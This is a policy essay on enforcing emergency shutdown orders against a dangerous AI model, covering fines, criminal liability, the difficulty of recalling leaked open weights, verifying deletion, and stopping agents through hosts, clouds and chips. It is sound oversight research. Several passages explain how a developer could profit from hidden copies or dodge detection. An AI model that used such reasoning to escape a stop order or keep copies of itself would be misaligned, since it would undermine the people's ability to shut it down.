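The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $109 million a day. A $20 million fine would be 18 percent of a day's revenue, $10 million would be 9 percent, and $2 million would be less than 2 percent. If OpenAI stood to lose all its revenue by obeying, none of these fines would deter it from disobeying, even if it were certain to be fined.

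OpenAI would lose much less than that. It could keep selling its other models, and many subscribers would wait or use an older one. It would also save part of the cost of running the model. Suppose the model brings in half of OpenAI's revenue, a shutdown loses 40 percent of that half, and OpenAI saves 40 cents in costs for every dollar of lost sales. OpenAI would then gain about $13 million a day by disobeying. A $20 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 65 percent, but a single $10 million fine would be too small even if OpenAI were certain to pay.

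The Next Web also reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, but a company that loses money overall can still gain by keeping a model on. It would keep paying for research and reserved chips during a shutdown, so losing sales would increase its loss. A day's revenue also leaves out some costs of obeying, since customers who move to a competitor may never return and investors may decide the company is worth less.

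The same fines would be ruinous for a smaller firm. If Harrow earns $500 million a year from Tern, just enough for H.R. 9917 to apply, its revenue is about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine of $20 million a day is nearly 15 times that, and would deter Harrow even if complying meant losing all its revenue and it saw only a 7 percent chance of having to pay. After 25 days at the maximum, Harrow would owe a full year's revenue. Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds little deterrence.

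Europe's percentage-based fine avoids this unevenness. If OpenAI earned $10 billion in each of four quarters, the maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.2 billion. The maximum penalty under H.R. 9917 would reach that sum after 60 days of defiance, but would be only $140 million after a week, so the European fine is potentially much larger in a short emergency. But the Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and a lump sum puts less pressure on a company that has already decided to pay it.

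A company that fails to build shutdown controls saves only the cost of building and maintaining them, so the fine should be compared with that cost rather than with revenue. The fine of $2 million a day adds up to $730 million a year, probably far more than the controls would cost a large provider that already runs most of them. However, *q* may be low, because a missing control could go unnoticed until officials need it. Regular shutdown exercises would expose it earlier.

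The chance of discovery also depends on where the model is running. If Harrow left Tern open to the public, any customer could prove it with one request. But if Harrow secretly kept a copy on research machines, the chance of discovery might be only 10 percent. Suppose that copy is worth $3 million a day to the company. The expected fine under H.R. 9917 is $2 million, so keeping the copy is profitable. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the expected fine would be $10 million and the copy would no longer be profitable. Inspections may therefore deter hidden copies more than doubling the fine would.

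### How the government would enforce an order

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary's duty to verify a shutdown begins only when the company confirms that it has obeyed. If Harrow says nothing, the Secretary can still issue subpoenas. Section 8 has no such checks, so the Attorney General would need evidence from another source, such as an auditor or an employee.

Before fining Harrow under H.R. 9917, the Secretary must give it reasonable notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary must then consider how serious the violation was, how much Harrow was to blame, its record, its efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation itself. The fine can cover every day Harrow disobeyed, including the days before the hearing, but a company with a respectable legal objection could reasonably expect to pay well below the maximum.

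Harrow could also challenge the procedure for imposing fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through its own hearings, because the accused had a right to a jury. Harrow would argue that the same applies to Homeland Security. The government could answer with *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let an agency impose fines for breaking workplace safety duties that Congress had newly created. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this dispute by having the Attorney General go to federal court to collect the fines.

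H.R. 9917's allowance for minor defects could also excuse a failed shutdown. A trivial violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The same applies to "a technical defect that results in a violation", and the text doesn't require that defect to be minor. If a software fault left Tern running in Frankfurt for four weeks after an order, Harrow could repair it on the 29th day and argue that it had never broken the law. This leniency makes sense for a mistake in a report but little sense for a failed shutdown, and Congress could fix this by excluding emergency orders.

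Both bills also let the government seek an injunction, a court order to comply. The Homeland Security Secretary can refer a case to the Attorney General even before a violation, and a court can grant "appropriate relief". Under section 8, the judge must order compliance once the government shows that someone has broken an emergency order or is about to. The government does not have to prove irreparable harm, which it normally must. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court, and a judge could impose new fines or jail the people responsible.

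### Who could go to prison?

H.R. 9917 penalizes only the company. Its executives could lose their jobs if the company is fined, but the bill would not subject them to personal fines or prison.

The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty applies to anyone who wilfully violates an order or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. Each conviction could bring up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. A chief executive who told engineers to keep Tern running would be the obvious defendant. An engineer who knew about the order and followed that instruction might be liable too, which gives staff a strong reason to refuse.

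"Wilfully" usually means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive whose lawyers had said the order did not cover research copies would have a defence. An executive might also have a defence if the company had never built working controls and could not carry out the order in time. Section 8 does not require such controls, so a company could reduce its executives' risk of prison by not building them.

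Section 8 also bars anyone accused of breaking a final order from arguing in that case that the order was invalid. They would have to challenge it in a separate lawsuit. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for wartime price controls in *Yakus* (1944), because the defendants had another way to contest the rules. That reasoning is harder to apply to a provisional order, since ordinary court review may be unavailable for 45 days. A prosecutor might hesitate to charge someone with breaking an order that no judge had yet been able to review.

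### A fine that comes too late

If agents running on Tern are doing $1 billion of damage an hour, the threat of penalties has to work in the first few minutes, when Harrow's managers decide whether to switch Tern off or call their lawyers. A hearing a month later would be too late to help, and even a large fine would not restore the money or bring back anyone who died.

A daily fine works badly on that timescale. If the deadline passes at 9 a.m., the maximum fine for that day is the same whether Harrow complies at 9:10 a.m. or at 11 p.m. An hourly fine would give Harrow a reason to comply sooner throughout the day. H.R. 9917 also doesn't require the order to state a deadline, while a section 8 order must include a timeline.

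Judges can do something similar over days with contempt fines. In 2023, Twitter delayed complying with a search warrant for records from Donald Trump's account, and Judge Beryl Howell set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day. Twitter complied three days late and owed $350,000. After two weeks the total would have passed $800 million. The case shows that a fine can start small and quickly become intolerable, but it does not prove that doubling would make an AI company close its main product, because Twitter had much less to lose by obeying. Neither July bill provides for a fine that grows this way.

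Companies may also obey at once for reasons unrelated to the fine. Anthropic cut off Fable within hours in June, under an export law that carries up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. But it also had to deal with the same government over future models, as did OpenAI when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of pressure less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Such pressure can be fast, but it works best on companies that need the government's goodwill, and it leaves them little reason to challenge a doubtful order in court.

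### What have fines done to large companies?

A daily fine close to the lower one in H.R. 9917 did not make Microsoft comply promptly with a European Commission order. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors technical information they needed to work with Windows. It later fined the company €1.5 million a day, about 1.6 percent of its daily revenue, for 187 days, or €280.5 million in total. Microsoft did not comply fully until October 2007, and the Commission fined it another €899 million, which a court reduced to €860 million.

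The Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems and fined it €5 million for each week it did not comply, up to €50 million. Apple, which was earning about $7 billion a week worldwide, reached the limit in March 2022, and the authority accepted its changes in June. These two cases show that rich companies can absorb modest periodic fines, but both were commercial disputes. A company would find it harder to defend keeping a dangerous model online while people were getting hurt.

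Turnover fines have changed behaviour more widely, at least for a while. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted for advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely. The study measures the effect of the whole law, not the fines alone, but the pattern suggests that companies respond to a high maximum fine at first and keep responding when regulators continue to scrutinise them.

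*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds over the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills saw that it was willing to punish. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. An agency that has never given a shutdown order has no such reputation, and emergencies may be too rare for it to earn one. It could build some of that reputation by enforcing the routine duties on controls and reporting.

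The evidence on personal liability is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with prison for knowingly false certifications. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) compared companies' accounts before and after the Act. Manipulation through accounting choices, which had risen since 1987, fell significantly after it passed. But companies did more to make their results look better by changing real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The Act also brought stricter audits and followed several huge scandals, so the study cannot show how much of the change came from fear of prison. The shift from one kind of manipulation to another is still a reason to expect evasion. Executives afraid of prison might switch Tern off and rush out a replacement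 with the same fault, which is why section 8's rule on derived models matters.

This evidence favours personal liability and frequent inspection over a somewhat larger daily fine. Prison has an advantage over any fine on a company, because the person who decides to disobey cannot pass the sentence on to shareholders.

### Whom the penalties miss

A foreign developer with no American staff, property or bank account has little reason to pay an American fine. H.R. 9917 allows investigations abroad only where other applicable law permits them. Europe has already had this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet. The French regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and told it to stop collecting data about people in France or pay €100,000 a day. When Clearview did not comply, the regulator added €5.2 million. The Dutch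 regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would look into holding its directors personally responsible. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

Penalties are a stronger threat to a foreign company that has a lot of American revenue to lose. Harrow's partner in Frankfurt, for example, might obey an American order because it wants to protect its American business.

Someone who keeps a copy of the weights under a false name faces almost no risk. If the government cannot identify the holder, *q* is close to zero, so raising the fine from $20 million to $20 billion makes no practical difference. Many holders would also fall outside the law even if officials found them. H.R. 9917 covers only large commercial providers, and section 8 requires acting together with Harrow, which a stranger who downloaded Tern a year earlier would rarely be doing.

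The fines are no more useful against a developer whose weights are already public, because Harrow cannot stop the thousand people who downloaded them, however large the daily fine. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could consider Harrow's good-faith efforts and reduce the fine to zero. A judge would also be unlikely to hold Harrow in contempt for failing to do something impossible.

Such a fine could still influence Harrow before it publishes the weights. Suppose Harrow expects a 2 percent chance of an order it could not fully obey, followed by a year of fines at $20 million a day. The expected cost is $146 million, which might persuade it to keep Tern closed. But if Harrow expects officials to excuse it from what it cannot do, the expected cost falls to almost zero.

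## Why can copied weights not be recalled?

A thousand people have downloaded Tern, and fining Harrow will not remove it from their machines. Recalling the model would mean finding every copy and making sure its holder deleted it without first making another. This is feasible when only a handful of known companies have copies, but it becomes practically impossible as the file spreads.

### How fast weights spread

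The largest open models already exceed one terabyte. In late July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 terabytes. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called K3 the world's largest open-weight model at the time.

The time needed to copy a file over a network is its size divided by the connection speed. File sizes are given in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, and copying it at a billion bits per second takes 8,000 seconds.

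| File | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A 17.6-gigabyte speech model | 2 minutes 21 seconds | 14 seconds |
| A one-terabyte model | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 terabytes | 3 hours 28 minutes | 21 minutes |

Many home connections are slower. At 100 megabits a second, K3 would take about 35 hours to download, which is inconvenient but would not stop anyone who wanted it.

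Anyone who has a copy can share it. If each holder passes on one copy in every round, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. For K3, ten rounds over one-gigabit connections would take less than a day and a half.

Model weights can be copied any number of times without losing quality. Publishers often list a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. A downloader who gets the same code from their copy can be confident that every bit is correct. Copying also leaves the original in place, so someone who hands back a drive containing Tern may still have another copy at home.

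### Why the file has no off switch

Running a downloaded copy of Tern requires no contact with Harrow. The usual format for open weights, called safetensors, stores only numbers and the labels needed to arrange them. A separate program reads the numbers and does the calculations. The holder chooses that program and can run it on a computer with no internet connection.

Harrow could write a program that runs the weights and checks a website every morning for a stop order. This would work for customers who chose to use it, but the same weights would run in other programs that never check. Training the model to obey a stop signal has a similar weakness, because a model receives only the input that the holder's program gives it. Harrow's signal would reach the model only if the holder passed it on.

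A company's service can log users' requests, but its model's weights cannot, because they are only a file of numbers. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page offering copies of a Microsoft speech model, mistakenly lists this logging among safeguards "baked into the released weights". Microsoft could keep such logs only where it ran the surrounding software itself.

Harrow cannot force a repair on anyone either. It can publish a safer version of Tern, but people with the old file decide whether to replace it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the developer's loss of control as a property of open-weight models, alongside easier customisation and local use. These properties are closely connected. A hospital may choose to run an open model locally so that no outside company can see its patients' records or cut off its service.

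Licences give developers some legal control over large businesses. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and, with its affiliates, earns more than $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot might be able to use that agreement to make a large host stop offering K3. The licence would be much less useful against a person running K3 privately, whom Moonshot would first have to find. Other companies began selling access almost immediately. On the day he wrote about K3's release, Willison found it available from seven providers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

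### Why 99 percent obedience is not enough

Suppose the government somehow identifies all thousand downloaders of Tern and orders them to delete it. Let *n* be the number of holders and *r* the chance that any one of them deletes every copy they have. If the holders act independently, then

expected number of holders who keep a copy = *n* × (1 − *r*)

chance that nobody keeps a copy = *r*ⁿ

If 1,000 people hold copies and each independently has a 99 percent chance of deleting theirs, ten are expected to keep a copy. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent. For a 50 percent chance of removing every copy, each holder would have to be 99.93 percent likely to delete theirs, and for a 99 percent chance, 99.999 percent likely.

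Real holders do not act independently. They read the same news and may use the same backup software, so their failures could come in clusters. This would make the chance that every copy is deleted somewhat higher than the formula gives, but the expected number of remaining copies would still be ten. A bigger problem is that holders with more reason to keep their copies would be more likely to be among those ten. Someone using Tern for fraud has the most reason to keep it, while a university that downloaded it for a class will probably delete it when asked.

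Partial deletion still helps when harm depends on how many people use the model. If hundreds of people were using Tern to write scam messages, removing 99 percent of the copies might prevent most of the fraud. It would help far less if the danger was that one person could use it to make a virus. The ten remaining copies could also grow to more than a thousand after seven rounds of sharing, if the number doubled each round.

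Nobody knows how many people hold a popular model. *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a list of popular models on Hugging Face, recorded 99,214 downloads of K3 on July 28 and later showed 2.45 million. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman) explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including requests that check a file without downloading it. The count does not separate people from automated systems, or new users from returning ones.

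Most of the 2.45 million downloads therefore cannot be treated as complete copies. If all of them were complete, Hugging Face would have sent out about 3.8 million terabytes of K3 alone. But if only one in a thousand gave a new holder a complete copy, there would be 2,450 holders, and if 99 percent of them obeyed a recall order, about 25 would still have the model.

### Why a list of banned files misses derived models

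A government could give websites and cloud companies a list of checksums for banned weights. Their software could quickly compare each upload with the list. This would catch exact copies but miss altered ones, because changing even one bit of a file changes its checksum.

People alter weights for ordinary reasons. A law firm may fine-tune a model by training it further on the firm's own documents. Someone with a cheaper computer may compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, for example as 0.73 instead of 0.7312. The compressed model can behave almost exactly like the original, though nearly every number in the file has changed. Others merge two models by averaging their weights, or rearrange a file to work with a particular program. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, for example, contains repackaged versions of a Microsoft image model, including one with eight-bit weights.

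A model trained on Tern's answers would be even harder to recognise from its file, because it need not share any of Tern's weight values or have the same number of weights.

Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family of more than 460 open models, has the most derived models on record. Rai (2026) reported on August 15, in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, that Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Alibaba counted more than 300,000 derived models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's count may include models on other sites, and neither count can include unpublished versions.

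Hugging Face also found that users added about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. If each took an hour to inspect, keeping up with this one family of models would require about 25 inspectors working eight hours a day, every day. Nearly all the files they inspected would presumably be harmless.

People also modify models that are already derivatives. The third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of models, many of them based on Alibaba's Qwen. Someone who fine-tunes one of the Qwen versions may name Unsloth rather than Alibaba as the source. Toh and Jain argue that attribution and accountability weaken each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model.

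Investigators can also look for relatives of a banned model by comparing weights instead of checksums. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so software that compares the numbers in two files can often detect that one came from the other. But investigators need both files, so they cannot check a model on a private computer that nobody has found. A match also shows only that the models are related. Officials would still have to test the derived model to find out whether compression or retraining had removed the ability that worried them or added a new one.

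Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would extend an order to altered versions regardless of their checksums, but officials would still have to find those versions and identify the people running them.

### Why a developer cannot prove it has deleted a model

Even if Harrow had never released Tern and had destroyed every copy, an outsider would have to take its word that none remained, because proving that no copy exists means ruling out every disk that might hold one.

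Training alone creates many places to check. If Harrow saved Tern every four hours during a 77-day training run, it would produce 462 checkpoints. The early ones would be weak, but the last few dozen might be nearly as capable as the finished model. Engineers move these files between data centres, back some up and delete others to save space, so Harrow itself might not have a complete record of them.

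According to Barnett, logs that nobody can alter would help, but someone could still have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry. The developer, which is trying to prove its honesty, could do this more easily than an outsider. Surveillance that begins once officials learn about the model may start after someone has taken a copy. Barnett describes verifiable deletion, which means proving to an outsider that every copy of the weights is gone, as an unsolved problem.

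Computer scientists can prove that a file has been deleted from a single device under certain conditions. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector fills the device's whole memory with random data and then checks that the device can return it. If it can, it had no room left for the old file. The inspector must know how much memory the device has and prevent it from communicating with other machines during the test. The method cannot show whether another copy of the file exists on a different device.

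Research on a related problem shows how much harder a general proof would be. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to check that a developer has made a model forget particular training data, such as one person's medical records. One approach logs the training steps so a checker can see how the model changed. But the developer controls the log and may be able to alter it without retraining the model. Another approach uses a cryptographic proof that the developer carried out a calculation correctly, so the checker doesn't have to repeat it all. Researchers have tried this on simple statistical models and neural networks.

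*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) finds that the size and slowness of such proofs are serious obstacles for large AI models. It also considers secure areas inside chips, which can give a signed report of the code they are running. Most of these areas have too little memory for a large model, though some newer AI chips protect much more. Even if engineers overcame these limits, the methods could show that Harrow had correctly changed one copy of Tern, but not whether Harrow had saved an unchanged copy beforehand.

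Encryption might work better if a developer planned for it before training. Harrow could encrypt every stored copy of Tern and keep the key only inside secure chips. Destroying the key would make all the encrypted copies useless, including any that Harrow had lost track of. An outsider would still have to trust that nobody had ever copied the key or taken readable weights out of the chips.

How much proof a government needs depends on whom it is dealing with. When the US government gives an order to an American company, sworn statements and inspections may be enough, because lying would be a crime and an employee might report it. Barnett is mainly concerned with rival states, which would have much less reason to believe each other.

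### LLaMA, and the first large leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who requested access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. BitTorrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face as well.

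Meta responded with copyright complaints. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had posted a notice about one of them. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, the company asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories because Meta's representative had said that most of the project's offshoots infringed its rights in the same way. These repositories held versions of a script for downloading LLaMA, not the weights themselves. The notice therefore removed hundreds of copies of the script from GitHub, but BitTorrent users could still share the model files.

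In a June letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta what it had done to track LLaMA's spread. They wrote that open models like LLaMA, once released to the public, "will always be available to bad actors". They also argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely, given how few protections it had included in the release.

The case is good evidence that takedown requests cannot easily undo a leak, but it does not show how many copies a determined company could get removed. This is because Meta had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the older model after July 2023, when it released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

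### Models that publishers tried to take back

Microsoft has withdrawn several open models, and at least three of them remained available elsewhere. In April 2024 its researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face.

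VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech, was available for longer. Microsoft released it on August 25, 2025. In a statement dated September 5, Microsoft said it had removed the speech-generation code after finding that people were using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose (*VibeVoice*, 2025). It also took down the weights of the largest version but left a smaller one online. According to AEmotion Studio, a user had uploaded a copy of the largest version on September 4. AEmotion Studio's page now offers the 17.6-gigabyte file and the code that Microsoft removed.

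The same thing happened with Mage-Flow, an image model that Microsoft released on July 22, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that the official pages had disappeared and that users were sharing copies. One of these users, M-vdBerg, describes in *Mage-Flow* downloading the weights around July 30 and re-uploading them unchanged, with checksums.

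M-vdBerg offers to remove the copy if anyone with rights to the model objects, so Microsoft could probably get that page taken down by asking. That would not affect copies that people had downloaded and never posted. Microsoft's legal position is also weaker than Meta's was with LLaMA, because Microsoft released both VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. The people who reposted them rely on that permission.

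Removing models from a website can fail in the same way, especially when the site gives advance notice. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to depict real people and gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. 404 Media found that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A government that announces a withdrawal before it takes effect could prompt people to save copies in the same way.

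These cases probably exaggerate how often copies survive, because reporters are less likely to write about a withdrawn model that nobody saved, and an obscure one may disappear unnoticed. All of these models were also far smaller than K3. But a dangerous frontier model would attract more attention than a speech generator, so more people would probably save it.

### When a recall might still work

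A recall has a reasonable chance of working when only a few known organisations hold the weights. If each holder is 99 percent likely to delete all its copies, the chance that every copy disappears is 97 percent with three holders, 90 percent with ten and about 61 percent with fifty. These figures assume that no holder has secretly passed on a copy. A developer that shares weights with selected partners can improve the odds through contracts, inspections and a register of every machine that holds the model.

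If model weights leak, the developer might prevent the first complete copy from getting out by closing the source before the download finishes. Someone downloading K3 at one gigabit a second would have only about 29 percent of it after an hour, and an incomplete set of weights normally won't run. At ten gigabits a second, the developer would have only 21 minutes to notice the leak and close the source. For a model the size of VibeVoice-Large, it would have less than two and a half minutes even at one gigabit a second, which leaves a person hardly any time to respond.

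Some models are also too large for most people to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3's weights takes at least 20 of them, not counting the memory needed for the calculations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* states that the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each fragment of text. That reduces the arithmetic, but different fragments use different weights, so the computer still needs quick access to all of them.

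This limits who can run K3 at home more than who can use it at all. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and three such servers would rent for about $81 an hour at August's median price. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the weights. A person can also store K3 on an ordinary drive today and wait for hardware to get cheaper. Until then, most people who want to use it will need a company that hosts the model or rents out the chips, and a government can usually find those companies.

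## If copies cannot be recalled, what can governments control instead?

Even when governments cannot find every copy of a model, they can give orders to the companies that run it for customers or rent out the chips it runs on. They can also act earlier, by delaying a release until they know more or by preventing the training of the most dangerous models.

### Download sites, hosts, clouds and chips

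Suppose Harrow has published Tern's weights, and officials then learn that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hugging Face could take down Tern's page within minutes of an order. That would stop people who look only on Hugging Face, but users could repost the files, perhaps on a foreign site. Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3, for example, links to ModelScope, a Chinese download site.

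Hosting companies load open weights onto their own chips and sell access to the model. They can cut customers off much as Harrow can on its own service. They could also check who their customers are, keep logs and limit suspicious use. The Little Tech Association, which represents startups, made this point in a July 2026 letter to the White House and the Commerce Department. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association argued that people will ordinarily use the largest models through such companies even when the weights are public.

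A cloud company that rents out bare chips may not know which model a customer is running. If officials name the customer, the company can quickly cut off the account. Finding an unnamed customer is harder, because thousands of legitimate businesses rent similar machines and the company would have to inspect their private work to find out who is running the model.

Controls on chips take much longer to have an effect. Perez points out that export controls restrict who can acquire chips, not what owners do with them. If new sales were banned, every chip already sold would still work.

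| Where officials act | What they can stop | Speed | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Easy access to new copies | Minutes to hours | Existing copies and other sites |
| Hosting companies | Use by their customers | Hours | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| Cloud companies | Use on rented chips | Hours, once officials name a customer | Customers nobody has identified |
| Chip sales | Growth in the number of places that can run the model | Months to years | Chips already sold, and smuggling |

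Suppose 70 percent of Tern's use goes through hosts that obey the order. If a third of that use moves to foreign hosts or chips that users rent themselves, total use falls by about 47 percent instead of 70. The users who move are likely to include those with the most to gain from Tern, such as criminals.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. Hyperstack, a cloud company, says K3 runs more efficiently on a large group of chips linked by fast connections. K3 divides many of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses 16 of them for each fragment of text. Different fragments go to different experts, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data.

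But 64 is a recommendation for serving many customers efficiently, and K3 can run on far fewer. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running open models, reports that eight of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, though the model barely fits in their memory. Eight B300s fit in one server. With the earlier B200, the minimum is 16. vLLM supported K3 on the day the weights came out, so officials could not count on a delay while engineers worked out how to run it.

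On 16 newer chips, the team generated up to 370 tokens a second for a single user. That rate would yield about 32 million tokens a day, plenty for one criminal group. The same chips could serve more people at once, though more slowly for each, but a service with millions of users would need many more chips. Controlling the large hosts could therefore take K3 away from most of the public, but anyone able to rent a few servers could still run it.

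Compression somewhat reduces the number of chips needed. Moonshot already stores most of K3's weights in four bits each, which brings the total to roughly 1.4 terabytes. Using two bits instead would reduce that to about 0.7 terabytes, which three B300s could hold, but the model's answers would probably get worse. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, reports that the compressed versions made by users still need several data-centre chips.

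Smaller models are likely to weaken these controls more than compression does. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about every eight months. Models that take less computing to train are often smaller and need fewer chips to run. If the number of chips needed to run a model as good as K3 also halved every eight months, which is only a guess, it would fall from eight B300s today to one in two years. Controls on hosts would then give governments time, but they would get weaker every year.

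### Orders that bind other people

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could stop Harrow's business partners from running an altered Tern under another name, but it would rarely apply to strangers who had downloaded the weights, because they would not be acting together with Harrow. Hosts are a less clear case, and a court might look at their relationship with the developer. Large companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, so a judge might decide that they are acting together with Moonshot. A small host that only downloaded the weights would have a better argument that it is acting alone.

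Congress could go further and make an order binding on anyone who knows about it. Officials could then notify Hugging Face, the other main hosts and the large cloud companies in one afternoon. Most businesses with lawyers and bank accounts would probably comply, which would remove Tern from ordinary products, but a fraudster with a private server would ignore the order.

Derived models make such a rule harder to apply fairly. A law firm might use a model merged from four others without knowing that one of them came from Tern. If the firm risked a penalty for not recognising this, it might avoid open models altogether. It would be fairer to start the duty when officials identify a particular version, and to give users a short period to switch unless the danger is immediate.

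Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of an original model is weak evidence of how safe its derivatives are, because people can remove the safeguards. A derivative can also be safer than the original, such as a small model that sorts invoices and can no longer answer questions about virology. An order that automatically covered every derivative would be quick to write but would stop many harmless uses.

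### Perez's plan, including what to do when a stop fails

Along with the duty to keep a working stop at every site, Perez proposes that the companies involved agree on a plan before an agent goes into use, because stopping it may require several of them to act together. Perez contrasts this with the response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily to contain it, but one participant later said that nobody could be forced to do anything because they would quit.

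Under the plan, the supervising agency could give emergency orders to hosts, cloud companies and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. It would have to identify the activity it wanted to stop and show that the order was necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. It would also have to give its reasons, limit disruption to other customers and state the conditions for resuming. Each order would expire after a short time unless renewed, and the people affected would get a prompt review.

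Such an order could reach a copy of Tern that Harrow does not know about. If investigators traced an attack to an account with the cloud company in Oregon, the agency could order the company to stop the account without first proving which model it was running. Perez would require the company to authenticate the order, and the agent could have no control over whether the company carried it out. For published weights, this works better than an order to the developer, but it still depends on tracing the activity to a machine that officials can reach. It also gives officials power over infrastructure that many innocent people use, so the time limit and prompt review are important.

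The plan would give regulators and independent evaluators a right to evidence. It would also let a hospital with credible evidence of a reason to stop a system trigger an evaluation and get a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Published weights make testing easier because evaluators don't need the developer's permission, but they make it harder to find out how people use the model because no company has a complete record.

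Perez assumes that some stops will fail and proposes ways to limit the damage:

- Machines that an agent controls would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use.
- Banks, hospitals and utilities would have to keep providing a minimum level of service during an interruption.
- Some actions, such as large transfers or deletions, would not become final until someone had time to cancel them.
- Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records that no agent could change.

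These protections may help most against copies nobody can find. If a bank holds a large transfer for an hour, the delay works whether the agent runs on Tern, K3 or a model officials have never heard of. Delays would also slow legitimate payments, so Perez would limit them to actions that could do enough harm to justify them. None of these measures would do much against someone using a model to design a virus.

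### Barnett's case for stopping dangerous training

Barnett argues that the best time to contain a catastrophically dangerous model is before it exists, because training takes thousands of chips and running the finished model takes only a few. If governments decided that further development was too risky, they would agree to ban training runs above a set amount of computing. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, inspect one another and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

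Barnett recommends preparations that would keep this ban possible, rather than imposing it now. Governments would locate AI chips, act against smuggling and require new chips to verify their location. They would discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead, and keep the equipment for making advanced chips in few countries. They would also fund research on monitoring, require developers to report new capabilities and begin talks between the United States and China.

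Barnett expects these preparations to be a small burden compared with losing the ability to stop later. That seems plausible for tracking new chips, since a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Discouraging sales to small buyers would be a greater burden, because a university or hospital that wanted to run an open model privately might have to rely on a cloud company that could cut it off.

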